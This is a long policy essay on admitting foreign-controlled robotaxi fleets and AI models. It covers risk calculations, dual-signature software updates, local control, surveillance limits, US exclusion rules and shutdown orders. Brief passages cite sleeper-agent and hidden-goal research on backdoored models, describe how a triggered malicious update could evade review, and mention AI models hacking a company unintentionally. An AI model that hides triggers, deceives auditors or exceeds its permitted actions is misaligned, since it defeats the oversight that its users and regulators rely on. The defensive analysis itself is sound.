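Some people would say that no number of prevented injuries could justify giving up a country's independence. A government that agrees can still use the calculation to show the harm from refusing the fleet, which would otherwise be easy to overlook. If the fleet would prevent 122 serious crashes a year and the expected harm from attacks is equivalent to 40, refusing it means an expected net loss equivalent to 82 serious crashes a year. Ministers can then say openly that they think the country's freedom of action is worth that much harm, and voters can disagree.

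### What waiting costs

*The Enemy of Good (Kalra and Groves, 2017)*, a study from the American research institute RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars onto the US market when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, the cars arrive in 2020, become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though people adopt them faster.

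Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how quickly people buy them. The early policy saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them, partly because the cars improve with experience. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband led a company that developed driverless vehicles, but said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the study.

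The study deals with crashes, and RAND treats cybersecurity as a separate issue that might also affect when the cars arrive, so the study doesn't show that a country should admit a foreign fleet. A small country's refusal wouldn't slow the technology much, since WeRide's cars can learn in other countries while Denmark waits. The small country would mainly lose the yearly gain. In the example of 10,000 cars, five years of waiting would mean about 610 serious-injury crashes that the fleet could have prevented. The people hurt in them would never know that a decision about robotaxis had played a part, which makes the harm from waiting easy for politicians to ignore.

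Allowing the cars on the road too early could also lead to deaths. Kalra thought a backlash after one bad crash might halt the whole industry, and that the best time to allow them was probably when they were somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". China's reported freeze on new permits after the Wuhan stoppage suggests the worry was reasonable.

### Average loss, worst loss or gradual admission

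A government that has made these estimates still needs a rule for choosing a fleet size. It could choose the size with the best expected result, meaning the gain minus the average harm. If the yearly chance of an attack is 3 percent for a fleet of any size, and harm again grows thirtyfold with each tenfold increase in cars, the expected result is best at about 19,000 cars. Beyond about 44,000, the average harm exceeds the gain.

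This approach uses all the available information, but its result depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If that chance is 6 percent instead of 3, the best size falls from 19,000 cars to about 4,500. A deeper objection is that an insurer can rely on averages because it covers a bad loss with the premiums from thousands of other policies, while a state that loses its ambulances during an invasion may not get another few decades to make up the loss.

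Alternatively, the government could limit the worst loss it will accept from one event, whatever the probability. It then wouldn't need to guess what a foreign government intends. With a limit of 1,000 serious crashes and the same assumption about harm, it would allow about 6,300 cars. It would have to count related companies together, as the American exemption for small manufacturers does. Otherwise, three operators from one home state could each bring 6,000 cars.

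A limit based on the worst case is hard to set because people can nearly always imagine something worse. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials concentrated on worst cases and neglected how unlikely they were. Domestic security spending rose by a total of more than $1 trillion over the following decade, an increase the article considers excessive. A limit is defensible if engineers can explain, step by step, how the worst case would happen, but much less so if the worst case is just the most frightening scenario anyone suggested. Refusing a system can also have a worst case. A country that rejects a foreign model for finding software flaws might avoid dependence on its operator but then lose its hospitals' computers to a flaw the model would have found.

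Admitting the cars gradually avoids some of these problems. The government might start with 1,000 cars and allow more only when the operator has met certain conditions. In the meantime, it can learn whether the cars prevent injuries on local roads, whether the operator explains its failures honestly, and how well the city copes without them for a day.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking of any AI policy whether the evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in. Evidence about road safety probably will, at least for ordinary injuries, but evidence about hostile intentions may not. A foreign government that hopes to use the fleet one day has a strong incentive to behave well while the fleet is small, so the host state can learn little from years of good behavior about what would happen in a crisis.

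A government should therefore base each increase on how easily it could stop using the system, as well as on the operator's record. If the city could replace the cars within a month when there were 1,000 but would need a year when there were 10,000, the country has lost most of its freedom to switch, even if nothing has gone wrong. Keeping the old taxis and buses in service costs money but keeps the decision reversible.

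Gradual admission also has a downside, because keeping the fleet at 1,000 cars instead of 10,000 for two years would mean about 220 more serious-injury crashes. For an attack as harmful as 2,000 such crashes, the delay is worthwhile if the government expects it to lower the chance of ever suffering that attack by about 11 percentage points. Merely postponing the decision would not achieve that, but it might be achieved if engineers spent the two years testing how to disconnect the fleet.

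For a system that people could come to depend on, it seems best to combine gradual growth, a limit based on a plausible worst case, and a break-even calculation at each stage to check that the caution is justified. This would be excessive for a system that can do little damage when it stops. If Google ended its earthquake alerts, a country that had kept its own warning network would lose only the extra protection, so such a country has little reason to refuse the alerts.

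### Who should decide

The operator shouldn't make this decision, because it receives the fares and bears little of the national loss. Government departments have biases too, because each is likely to focus on the effects it is held responsible for. A transport ministry gets credit for safer roads, while a security service gets blamed for an attack but not for the crashes that a rejected fleet would have prevented.

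The American rule on connected cars illustrates the second bias. When someone asked BIS to assess the rule's environmental effects, it replied that its authority covered only national security threats from adversary countries. GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the rule's cost at $160 million to $250 million a year. It describes the benefits, including a lower chance of a "catastrophic attack", without putting a figure on them. It mentions supply disruptions and weaker American carmakers among the possible harms, but not injuries that Chinese driving systems might have prevented.

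A break-even figure would make such a decision easier to judge. For example, if a catastrophic attack through connected cars would cost a hypothetical $10 billion, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of one by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself. Members of Congress could then debate whether the rule would plausibly reduce the risk that much.

For the robotaxi fleet, the transport ministry could estimate the injuries prevented, and engineers from outside the operator could estimate the harm from a mass stop. Both estimates could be made public. The security service usually can't publish its view of the threat, but it could tell a parliamentary committee whether it thinks the yearly chance of a mass stop is above or below the break-even figure, without revealing its sources.

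Elected ministers or parliament should then make the choice, because the last step involves deciding how many injuries the country would accept to keep its freedom of action, and no expert can decide that for everyone else. A city council should not make the choice alone, because the whole country would share the risk.

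## Choosing safeguards in ownership, operation and design

A government that decides to admit the robotaxi fleet still has to set the terms. Each safeguard closes only one or two control points, so a country can pay for several and someone abroad may still be able to stop its cars.

### The Swiss arrangement with Baidu

PostBus, Switzerland's public bus company, is testing Baidu's robotaxis in the east of the country under the name AmiGo. The Federal Roads Office's overview of trials, *Übersicht über abgeschlossene Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026), lists a permit that runs until June 2029 and covers five cars at first and 20 more later. Tests with a safety driver and no passengers began on June 1, according to PostBus' *AmiGo granted FEDRO permit and begins hands-free testing with safety drivers* (2026), and PostBus expects regular service to begin in 2027.

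In *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London*, Syrytczyk recommends PostBus's arrangement in Switzerland as a model for Britain, where Baidu plans to use the same cars. Syrytczyk writes that PostBus owns the cars, controls their operation, keeps the data, and can take them apart to look for a hidden switch. The remote staff must be in Switzerland and have Swiss driving licenses.

Swiss sources confirm much of this. PostBus runs the control center itself. Scherwey (2026) explains in *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* that Swiss law requires operators based in Switzerland to supervise driverless vehicles. The rule about remote staff therefore applies to other suppliers too and wasn't a concession by Baidu. The head of AmiGo's operations states in PostBus' *What sets AmiGo in motion* that PostBus stores all the data the cars collect and transfers none of it to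 Baidu.

Neither PostBus's descriptions of AmiGo nor ASTRA's overview mentions who owns the cars or whether PostBus may dismantle them. PostBus plausibly has both rights, and Ruter could test its buses inside a mountain because it possessed them. But a country that copies the arrangement should get ownership and the right to dismantle the cars in writing.

The promise about data also needs a clearer definition. In the same interview, the head of operations says that feedback from the road is used directly to develop Baidu's systems. Both statements can be true if PostBus describes problems in words and keeps the recordings. But a written report that a car hesitated at a certain gate at 6:40 a.m., behind three army trucks, is also data. If PostBus sends very little, Baidu's model will learn more slowly about Swiss roads, and passengers will lose some of the benefit of a system that learns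 worldwide.

The largest gap concerns the software. Baidu supplies the driving technology and continues to develop it, but PostBus's accounts don't cover who signs the updates. Baidu probably signs them, for the same reason that Pony.ai probably does in Zagreb. PostBus also hopes to take over more operational tasks "in the long term", which suggests that Baidu still performs some of them. Baidu may be able to change how every car drives, even if PostBus decides who helps a stuck car.

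Under one of the permit's conditions, a remote driver may move a car that is blocking the road only in steps of 50 centimeters, at no more than 5 kilometers an hour. A hacker with the remote driver's password could therefore block a street but could hardly run anyone over. However, the car's software enforces this limit, so whoever signs the next update could remove it.

Local staff are expensive, too. The permit starts driverless operation with one remote worker for each car and later allows two workers for four cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 10,000 would need 5,000 workers on duty at once. Each worker would have to oversee many more cars before a large fleet paid for itself, and the operator would be tempted to hire staff in countries with lower wages.

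The table matches the main safeguards to the control points they close.

| Safeguard | What it closes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ownership | The supplier's power to take the cars back | The price of the fleet | The owner can park the cars but can't run them alone |
| Local remote staff | Commands from abroad | Wages | The supplier keeps a login of its own |
| Right to inspect | Hidden connections and switches | Experts and time | The next update changes what the inspectors saw |
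| Local data storage | Observation from abroad | Slower learning | Engineers abroad can log in, or local officials misuse the data |
| Host-state signature | Updates nobody local has approved | Reviewers and delay | The harmful behavior doesn't appear in tests |
| Staged updates | One bad update stopping every car | Slower repairs | The fault appears only after every car has the update |
| Local safe stop | Dependence on a live connection | Maps, backup parts and parking space | The cars stop in the traffic lane |
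| Limit on fleet size | None, but it limits the harm | Injuries the missing cars would have prevented | Related companies each bring a fleet |
| Second supplier | One operator's power to stop everything | Duplicate depots, staff and reviews | Both suppliers share a cloud company or a home state |

### How Uptane divides control of updates

Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute designed Uptane, a system for updating car software securely. They assumed that thieves would sometimes steal a signing key, so they divided the work between two servers, called repositories, that use different keys.

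The image repository holds the approved software and a signed list describing each file. The list includes each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator needs the keys that sign this list only when it releases something new, so it can keep them offline, for example in a safe. The director repository specifies which file each car should install. It has to respond to requests from cars all day, so its keys are usually on a connected computer, where a hacker can reach them more easily.

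An update then goes through these steps:

1. The car sends the director a signed list of the software it has now.
2. The director replies with a signed instruction to install, say, version 8 of the driving model, and includes the file's hash.
3. The car gets the image repository's signed list and checks that it contains version 8 with the same hash.
4. The car checks that both lists are current and that neither would take it back to an older version with a known flaw.
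5. The car downloads the file, calculates its hash and installs it only if everything matches.

A hacker who controls only the director can't make a car run new malicious code if the car checks its updates properly, because the code isn't on the image repository's list. The hacker can still hold back a repair or choose approved files that work badly together. Someone who steals only the keys to the image repository can approve malicious code, but the director won't instruct any car to install it.

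Uptane allows simple computers inside a car to check only the director's signature, because the full check takes more memory and processing. A host state would want the full check on any computer that controls the brakes, the steering or the power supply. The power supply was the part of the Yutong bus that worried Ruter.

None of this restrains the operator if it holds every key, as carmakers normally do. But Uptane can require several signatures on the same list, and the host state could hold one of the required keys. A robotaxi would then accept a new driving model only if both the operator and the host state had signed it. If each key had a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of both being stolen in the same year would be one in 10,000.

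The host state has to prevent the operator from switching off this arrangement. Cars that use Uptane rely on a master list, called the root, which names the valid keys and the number of signatures required. If the operator can change the root by itself, it can remove the host state's key in the next update, so changes to the root should also require both signatures. The car's software must also actually enforce the signature checks. An inspector can test this by offering a car an update that lacks the host state's signature, though the test would miss a secret way around the check.

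### What the host state's signature can't do

The reviewers could run a new driving model through recordings of local traffic and then try it on a closed track. They would probably notice if it handled roundabouts badly or contacted an unknown server, but they would be much less likely to notice if it stopped the car on one particular date. The sleeper agent experiments showed that a language model can behave well until a trigger appears, and nobody can find such a trigger by reading a driving model's parameters.

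More access improves their chances. In the hidden-goal experiment, only the teams that could examine the model and its training data found the goal. Article 13 of the Swiss government's ordinance on automated driving (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren*, 2024) lets ASTRA require makers of driverless vehicles to give it access to the software, the relevant training data and the definitions of the test scenarios. AmiGo is a trial with individually approved cars, so some of the ordinance may not apply to it. For a permanent fleet, this right of access is one of the most useful a host state could have, provided it employs people who can use it.

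A signature on software also does not prevent the misuse of ordinary commands. If the cars already obey a legitimate instruction to pull over, an operator under orders can send it to all of them without changing any code. The operator could also put a false map or list of closed roads in the data that the cars download every morning. The host state could require its signature on maps too, and have the cars reject any command that would stop more than a few of them unless a local control center confirms it.

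A targeted attack would be harder to hide if the host state's cars had to run exactly the same file as cars in the operator's home city. The host state could check this by comparing the files' hashes. A malicious file would then also be running in cars in Wuhan or San Francisco, although it could still use the car's location as its trigger.

Every review delays repairs. Suppose the operator sends four urgent repairs a year, the host state holds each one for three days, and each day of delay causes an average of 0.5 serious-injury crashes. The reviews then cause six such crashes a year. If an attack would do as much harm as 2,000 of these crashes, the reviews are worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of the attack by more than 0.3 percentage points. Delay is more dangerous when the repair closes a security flaw, because attackers can study the new version on cars elsewhere while the host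 state's cars still have the flaw.

An emergency procedure could let engineers on duty approve a small repair within hours and complete the full review afterward. An operator under orders might label a malicious update as urgent, so the procedure should cover only changes that people can read line by line, which excludes new driving models. Officials also have a reason to review slowly, because they will share the blame for a bad update they signed but may escape it for a crash that happened while they were checking. Publishing how long each review took would put some pressure on them to work faster.

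### What the UN regulations cover

Rules for cars already require some of these safeguards. UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, which includes identifying risks, testing defenses, watching for attacks and responding to them. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The maker has to protect updates against tampering, keep track of which approved vehicles have which software, and make sure that if an update fails, the car returns to the old version or goes into a safe state.

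The Swiss ordinance requires both certificates, and a third for safety management if the vehicle is driverless. If a certificate becomes invalid, owners may no longer use the driving systems it covers until the maker proves that another certified system protects them. This gives Switzerland a strong penalty for carelessness, but Switzerland may be relying on a foreign authority's checks, because the certificate can come from another country.

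The regulations assume that the maker is the defender. Regulation 155 lists employees who abuse their access to the maker's servers among the threats, but a maker that follows its own government's orders could still pass every check. Certification therefore reduces the risk from criminals and mistakes, while the host state's signature addresses the risk from the maker itself.

Switzerland also requires the recorder in each car to log which software version was running at every crash, serious fault and emergency maneuver. If 100 cars stop on the same night, investigators can quickly find out whether they had all just received the same update. Baidu still hadn't published this kind of information months after its cars stopped in Wuhan.

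### Keeping a bad update or a lost connection from stopping every car

An operator with 10,000 cars can send an update to 100 of them on the first day, 1,000 on the second and the rest on the third. If the update makes cars stop within a few hours, the city has to clear away 100 cars instead of 10,000. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for the type of update that caused its 2024 outage.

Staging works less well against faults that take time to appear. An update that caused one extra serious crash every million miles would make the cars far more dangerous than human drivers. But 100 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would take two months to drive a million miles. Staging also can't catch an expiring security certificate or a deliberate trigger that waits until every car has the new version.

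The cars also need to work well without a connection. The Swiss ordinance requires a driverless car to begin a maneuver that minimizes risk when it has a serious fault or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. PostBus' *What is AmiGo?* lists such a maneuver among the car's safety features. In Wuhan and San Francisco, however, cars blocked the roads by stopping. A better rule would require a car that loses its connection to leave the traffic lane and drive slowly to a parking place whose location is stored on board, without needing permission from a server.

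A malicious update could remove that ability, so the ability should run on a separate computer whose software only a local workshop can change. The extra computer makes every car more expensive, and the city has to find space for the cars when the connection fails. If the center has room for 2,000 cars and 5,000 are there at the time, the other 3,000 need somewhere else to go.

Manual controls are a useful last resort. AmiGo's cars have steering wheels, and ASTRA allows people to drive them by hand anywhere in Switzerland. Police officers could clear a junction much faster by driving the cars away than by using tow trucks, as long as the manual controls work without Baidu's servers. A government loses this option if it lets operators remove the steering wheel.

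The 25-car limit on AmiGo keeps both the danger and the benefit very small. If the cars did as well as Waymo's and each drove 60,000 miles a year, together they would prevent about one serious-injury crash every three years. The trial is mainly valuable because it lets PostBus and ASTRA practice inspecting and running the cars, and could let them practice stopping them, at a scale where a failure would do little harm.

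A second supplier gives the city some service if the first one fails, but an independent one can be hard to find, as Switzerland's current trials show. WeRide supplies the technology for a small robotaxi fleet in the Furttal, near Zurich. That could help if Baidu's servers failed, but WeRide and Baidu have the same home government. The Swiss company LOXO runs an automated van in Bern, but it carries only goods. LOXO would need a long time to replace a passenger service, so Switzerland will need its ordinary buses for years.

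### Where a general AI model runs

When hospitals and ministries use a general AI model, the host state can keep a working copy, or at least a substitute, on its own territory, because a model's parameters are a file that can run wherever there are enough suitable chips. A city that relies on robotaxis does not have this option.

| Arrangement | Who can cut it off | Who could read what users type | How current it is |
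|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosting | The developer or its home state, within hours | The developer, and its home state with a legal order | Fully current |
| Foreign model on servers the host state controls | Nobody abroad at once, but the developer can refuse new versions | Whoever runs the servers | Current at first, then ages |
| National model | The host state, or eventually its chip suppliers | Whoever runs the servers | Usually well behind |
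| Open-weight model on domestic servers | Nobody abroad, once the host state has a copy | Whoever runs the servers | Some months behind |

Foreign hosting is usually the cheapest way to get the best model. The June shutdown of Fable showed how quickly access can end, so foreign hosting suits work that can wait or that people can still do themselves.

"Domestic hosting" may mean only that a foreign company rents space in a local data center and still runs the model itself. An order from the company's home government would then be as effective as if the model were hosted abroad. The Pentagon has a stronger arrangement, with copies of Claude on systems that Anthropic can't enter. A small country may not be able to get this. The developer would worry that someone might steal the parameters, and American export law covers sending them abroad more clearly than it covers answering questions from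 foreign users. Even with its own copy, the country would depend on the developer for new versions.

A national model avoids that dependence but is expensive and hard to keep up to date. In 2025, two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model with public parameters and documented training data. Researchers can look for planted or biased material in the data, which they can't do with most commercial models. But Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models when it came out, and its developers trained it on American Nvidia chips. A national model may suit public services in a small language, where being able to inspect it matters more than top performance, but it would be a poor choice as a country's only tool for finding software flaws.

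Open-weight models now offer a better fallback for most purposes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A hospital using a model to draft letters to patients would hardly notice the difference.

Open models' lag behind closed ones matters more in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. A country that relied on an open model as its fallback would have roughly the same tools as criminals who download it, but could be half a year behind a foreign intelligence service with access to closed models. It should therefore try to keep access to a leading model for cybersecurity and use the open one if that access ends.

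Downloading a Chinese model and running it on an isolated domestic server prevents Beijing from withdrawing it or reading what users type. It doesn't remove anything someone planted in the model during training. But the downloaded copy doesn't change, so testers can spend months examining the same version a hospital uses, whereas a hosted model can change before they finish.

The fallback also has to work on the day the hospital loses the foreign model. The hospital needs the chips, staff who know how to run the open model, and software that can switch to it. It could use the open model for routine work so the chips aren't idle, and turn off the foreign model for one day every few months. If the wards can't manage without it, the hospital will find out while it can still turn the foreign model back on.

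### When the danger is the host government

Local control takes power from a foreign company and gives much of it to the host government. The strongest objection to these safeguards is that this transfer may make people less safe. A foreign intelligence service has little interest in where a nurse in St. Gallen goes after work, but her own government can fine her, dismiss her from a public job or arrest her.

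Governments have misused this sort of power before. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt ordered the country's internet and phone companies to cut service. A government with a local shutdown switch could stop every robotaxi near a demonstration, or use journey records to find out who attended. Stable democracies have also spied on their citizens. In 1989, a Swiss parliamentary commission revealed that the federal police had kept about 900,000 secret files on people and organizations. *Überwachungsapparat auf Rädern* (Lobe, 2026) reports that American police are already interested in robotaxi cameras, and robotaxis with many cameras are now being tested in Switzerland.

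The danger raised in the objection is real, but leaving control abroad often doesn't prevent it. The British firm Vodafone was one of the companies that obeyed Egypt's order, and it said it had no choice under Egyptian law. A foreign operator with cars, staff and a permit in the country is also easy to pressure. An operator that keeps the data and the commands abroad can more realistically refuse, but its passengers then have to trust both the operator and its home government.

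It would be better to let the host state refuse software changes but not command the cars. If every update needs signatures from both the operator and the host state, neither can change the software alone. The two could still cooperate against passengers, and the host state could misuse its power to refuse. It might block a security fix so that its spies can keep using the flaw, much as the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years. A refusal should therefore require written reasons and expire soon unless a court extends it. The host state's key could also be split among the roads office, the data protection commissioner and a court-appointed engineer, with any two of them needed to sign.

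Police should also need a judge's order to get journey records or camera footage. The order should name a person or an incident and cover a limited period. The operator should tell the people affected once doing so no longer endangers the investigation, so that they can challenge the order. Police will sometimes have to stop a car immediately, for example during a kidnapping, so they could be free to stop one car without waiting for a judge. A police order to stop more than 20 cars would lapse after 24 hours unless a judge approved it.

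Legal limits on the use of data help but are incomplete. The Swiss Federal Council allows data from a car's recorder to be used only for certain purposes, such as analyzing accidents, investigating traffic offenses and preparing expert opinions for civil cases. These limits cover only the recorder, and more general law governs app bookings and camera images. PostBus (2025) promised to follow Swiss data protection law and the EU's equivalent, the GDPR. Officials can also break such rules. In 2021, police in the German city of Mainz obtained records from Luca, a contact-tracing app, to look for witnesses to a fatal fall, although the law allowed their use only for controlling infections.

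Deleting data is safer than keeping it and relying on a rule to protect it. The cars can process most pictures on board and delete them within minutes unless there is a crash. The operator can delete the link between a passenger's name and a journey once the time for disputing the fare has passed. But the police will sometimes lose evidence of a serious crime, and engineers will lose examples that could have made the cars safer. Some limits can be mechanical. A passenger should always be able to open the doors by hand, so that nobody can lock them inside.

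Logs make it harder to hide abuse. Every command and records search should create an entry with the time, the person and the legal basis. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, nobody can quietly delete or alter an old entry, because the later ones would no longer match. The roads office, the operator and the data protection commissioner could each keep a copy. But a log can't stop an order that everyone carries out openly, and it won't record an official photographing a screen.

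Outsiders need access to some of these records. On November 30, 2026, ASTRA released an overview of events in the AmiGo trial under Switzerland's freedom of information law. It includes an accident on November 10 in which a reversing vehicle touched a test car that a safety driver was steering by hand, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle*. The overview discloses that someone was hurt without identifying the person or describing the injury, which is about the right balance for a public record. Local politicians can also ask questions. A member of a cantonal parliament who sent the government written questions about the trial in November 2025 received an answer within ten weeks, as Regierungsrat Appenzell Ausserrhoden's *Schriftliche Anfrage Glen Aggeler, Herisau; Sparmassnahmen; ÖV der Zukunft; Postauto testen Robotaxis* (2026) shows.

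All of these protections require judges and officials who can say no to the government. Without them, local storage and a local shutdown switch would mainly help the government control its people, and an operator would have good reason to refuse to provide either. People there would probably be safer with a small fleet that collects very little data, even though it would prevent fewer injuries.

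## Choosing laws and agreements between states

An operator will usually accept a second signing key or a local control room only if a law or permit requires it. No national law can remove every danger. Denmark could refuse a bad update from WeRide, but it couldn't stop China from ordering the company to withdraw. The table is ordered roughly from measures one government can adopt alone to those that need the agreement of several states, then of most major powers.

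| Option | Who has to agree | What people could gain | Effect on the host state's security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by origin | One state | Protection from a hostile operator, but more ordinary crashes if no one replaces its cars | One foreign government loses control, and the remaining suppliers gain some |
| Review before release | One state | Fewer dangerous systems in use | Better knowledge of the control points |
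| Emergency shutdown | One state | A quick end to a harmful incident | Less damage at home, but possible loss of services abroad |
| Mutual recognition | Two or more states | Earlier access to tested systems | Lower costs, but reliance on foreign inspectors |
| Guaranteed supply | Several states, including the home state | Essential services that survive a withdrawal | Weaker foreign threats to withdraw |
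| Jointly run system | Many states | Access that doesn't depend on one government | No state commands the system alone, but all depend on it |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival powers, without a treaty | Possibly fewer reckless AI projects | Great powers restrain one another, and small states have little say |

### Excluding systems because of their origin

The United States has chosen to exclude certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected cars. BIS's final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it. BIS says the rule is needed because China or Russia could force companies to share data or allow remote access to cars on American roads.

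The ban on software from the two countries starts with model year 2027. A ban on new connected cars from manufacturers with close enough ties to either country starts the same model year, even if they build the cars in the United States. The ban on hardware starts with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029, for parts without a model year. Certain importers and manufacturers must also certify every year that they comply, according to BIS.

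A Chinese robotaxi operator can't avoid the rule by keeping its cars and selling only rides. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, a law firm's summary, explains that the rule also bars these manufacturers from offering commercial services with self-driving cars. But the rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 metric tons). The Yutong bus that Ruter tested weighs far more, so the rule wouldn't have blocked it.

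The rule also affects companies that nobody suspects of working for Beijing. In June 2026, Ford was seeking permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). American dealers had sold some of the affected models for years.

Congress may now go further. In early December, four members from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026) reports that the draft adds Iran and North Korea and covers resale as well as import, production and sale. Vehicle and software restrictions would begin in 2027 and hardware restrictions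 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*.

The bill to ban Chinese cars had passed neither chamber by December 4. Stumpf, in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, expected the House to vote the following week, when the bill would need a two-thirds majority. The ban would last at least 15 years, which is a long time to keep one rule in law when a single software update can change who controls a car.

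The bill's ownership thresholds are one of the disputed points. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, reported in July that they could affect carmakers based outside China. Mercedes-Benz is the obvious example, because the Chinese carmaker BAIC and the chairman of Geely, another Chinese carmaker, have each held nearly 10 percent of the company. A low threshold could keep out cars even if engineers in Germany write and update their software. Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial revision before it could become law.

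The bill's supporters openly say they also want to protect American industry. Senator Elissa Slotkin called it "an issue of both economic and national security" and said millions of jobs were at stake, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but because the ban also serves that aim, it is poor evidence of how dangerous the cars are. A foreign government that copied the ban without a car industry to protect would bear the costs and get only the security benefit.

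That benefit may be small where few operators remain. If the country with four robotaxi companies in the earlier example excludes the two Chinese ones, and the other two keep their relative shares, the American company's share of the market rises from 20 to 67 percent. Concentration by home state rises from 5,400 to about 5,600, so the country has exchanged dependence on China for almost equal dependence on the United States. It may reasonably prefer this, since an American operator can challenge the US government in court. But the main weakness of exclusion is still that a car's origin is only a rough guide to who can stop it.

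### Reviewing a system before its release

A security review assesses an AI system itself rather than its country of origin. Rasser argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of advanced AI models, so officials resort to emergency export controls and private pressure. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency that would treat every developer's models alike and have its own legal power to impose remedies in proportion to the problem. This was still a proposal in December 2026.

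Rasser expects critics to say that the industry would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it. He replies that something like capture has already happened, because the June shutdown followed one company's unvalidated claims about another company's product. This is a good argument against the present arrangement but doesn't prove that an agency would do better. Its staff would deal with the same few companies every week and might hope to work for them later. Publishing the reasons for each decision and making reviewers wait before joining those companies would help.

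A review also starts to go out of date as soon as the operator changes something. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a remedy based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe, with evidence for each. Any later event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require every relevant developer to improve its security.

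Ortega wrote this for general AI models, but it would suit the robotaxi fleet too. The operator might claim that nobody outside the host state can stop more than 20 cars at once. If the operator then found that an old login in Shenzhen could stop 500, it would have to report the login the next day, even though every car was still running. Under a rule that covered only accidents, the government might not hear about the login until someone had used it.

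The agency should be able to reject vague claims, because an operator that promised only "appropriate security" would almost never have an incident to report. The agency also has to either rely on the operator to report honestly or look for problems itself. The biggest obstacle for a small country may be paying enough experts to do this for each foreign system.

### Ordering a shutdown

In July 2026, American lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The lawmakers cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. Other proposals followed, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill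 AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

Where someone intervenes to shut down an AI system matters a great deal. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a shutdown could act on anything from chips and power supplies to software and network connections. The person with technical control at each level may not work for the developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data center. The table applies this to a robotaxi fleet.

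| Where someone could act | Who would have to do it | What could stop |
|---|---|---|
| One car | The operator | Only that car |
| One version of the driving model | The operator | Every car using that version, including cars abroad |
| The cars' mobile connections | Phone companies | The whole local fleet, possibly in traffic |
| Cloud servers | The cloud company | The fleet, and other customers if the order is too broad |
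| A data center's power | The data center or power company | Everything that runs in the building |

CSET's researchers recommend finding the least disruptive action that will end the incident, and identifying beforehand who can take it and how to reach them. For robotaxis, broad actions may be the most dangerous. Cutting the mobile connection could leave thousands of cars standing in the road, which may be what an attacker wanted. The law should therefore allow orders to park the cars as well as to switch them off.

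The longer an order lasts, the more evidence it should require. In the example of 10,000 cars, keeping the fleet off the road leads to about one extra serious-injury crash every three days. A one-day stop is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-6,000 chance of preventing an attack that would cause 2,000 such crashes. A 90-day stop leads to about 30 extra crashes, so the chance would have to exceed 1.5 percent. Officials could therefore issue a one-day order on little evidence but should have to present more each time they extend it. This calculation counts only crashes. Stopping an AI model that helps run a hospital could do serious harm even in one day.

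One reasonable arrangement would let a named minister order a 24-hour shutdown on written evidence and require a judge to approve any extension. The July bill's test, as Law360 describes it, is whether a system is capable of catastrophic harm. Taken literally, that could cover many systems that have done nothing wrong, since a good hacking model or a large enough fleet is always capable of harm. A better test would be whether the harm is under way or close, and whether something less than a shutdown would prevent it.

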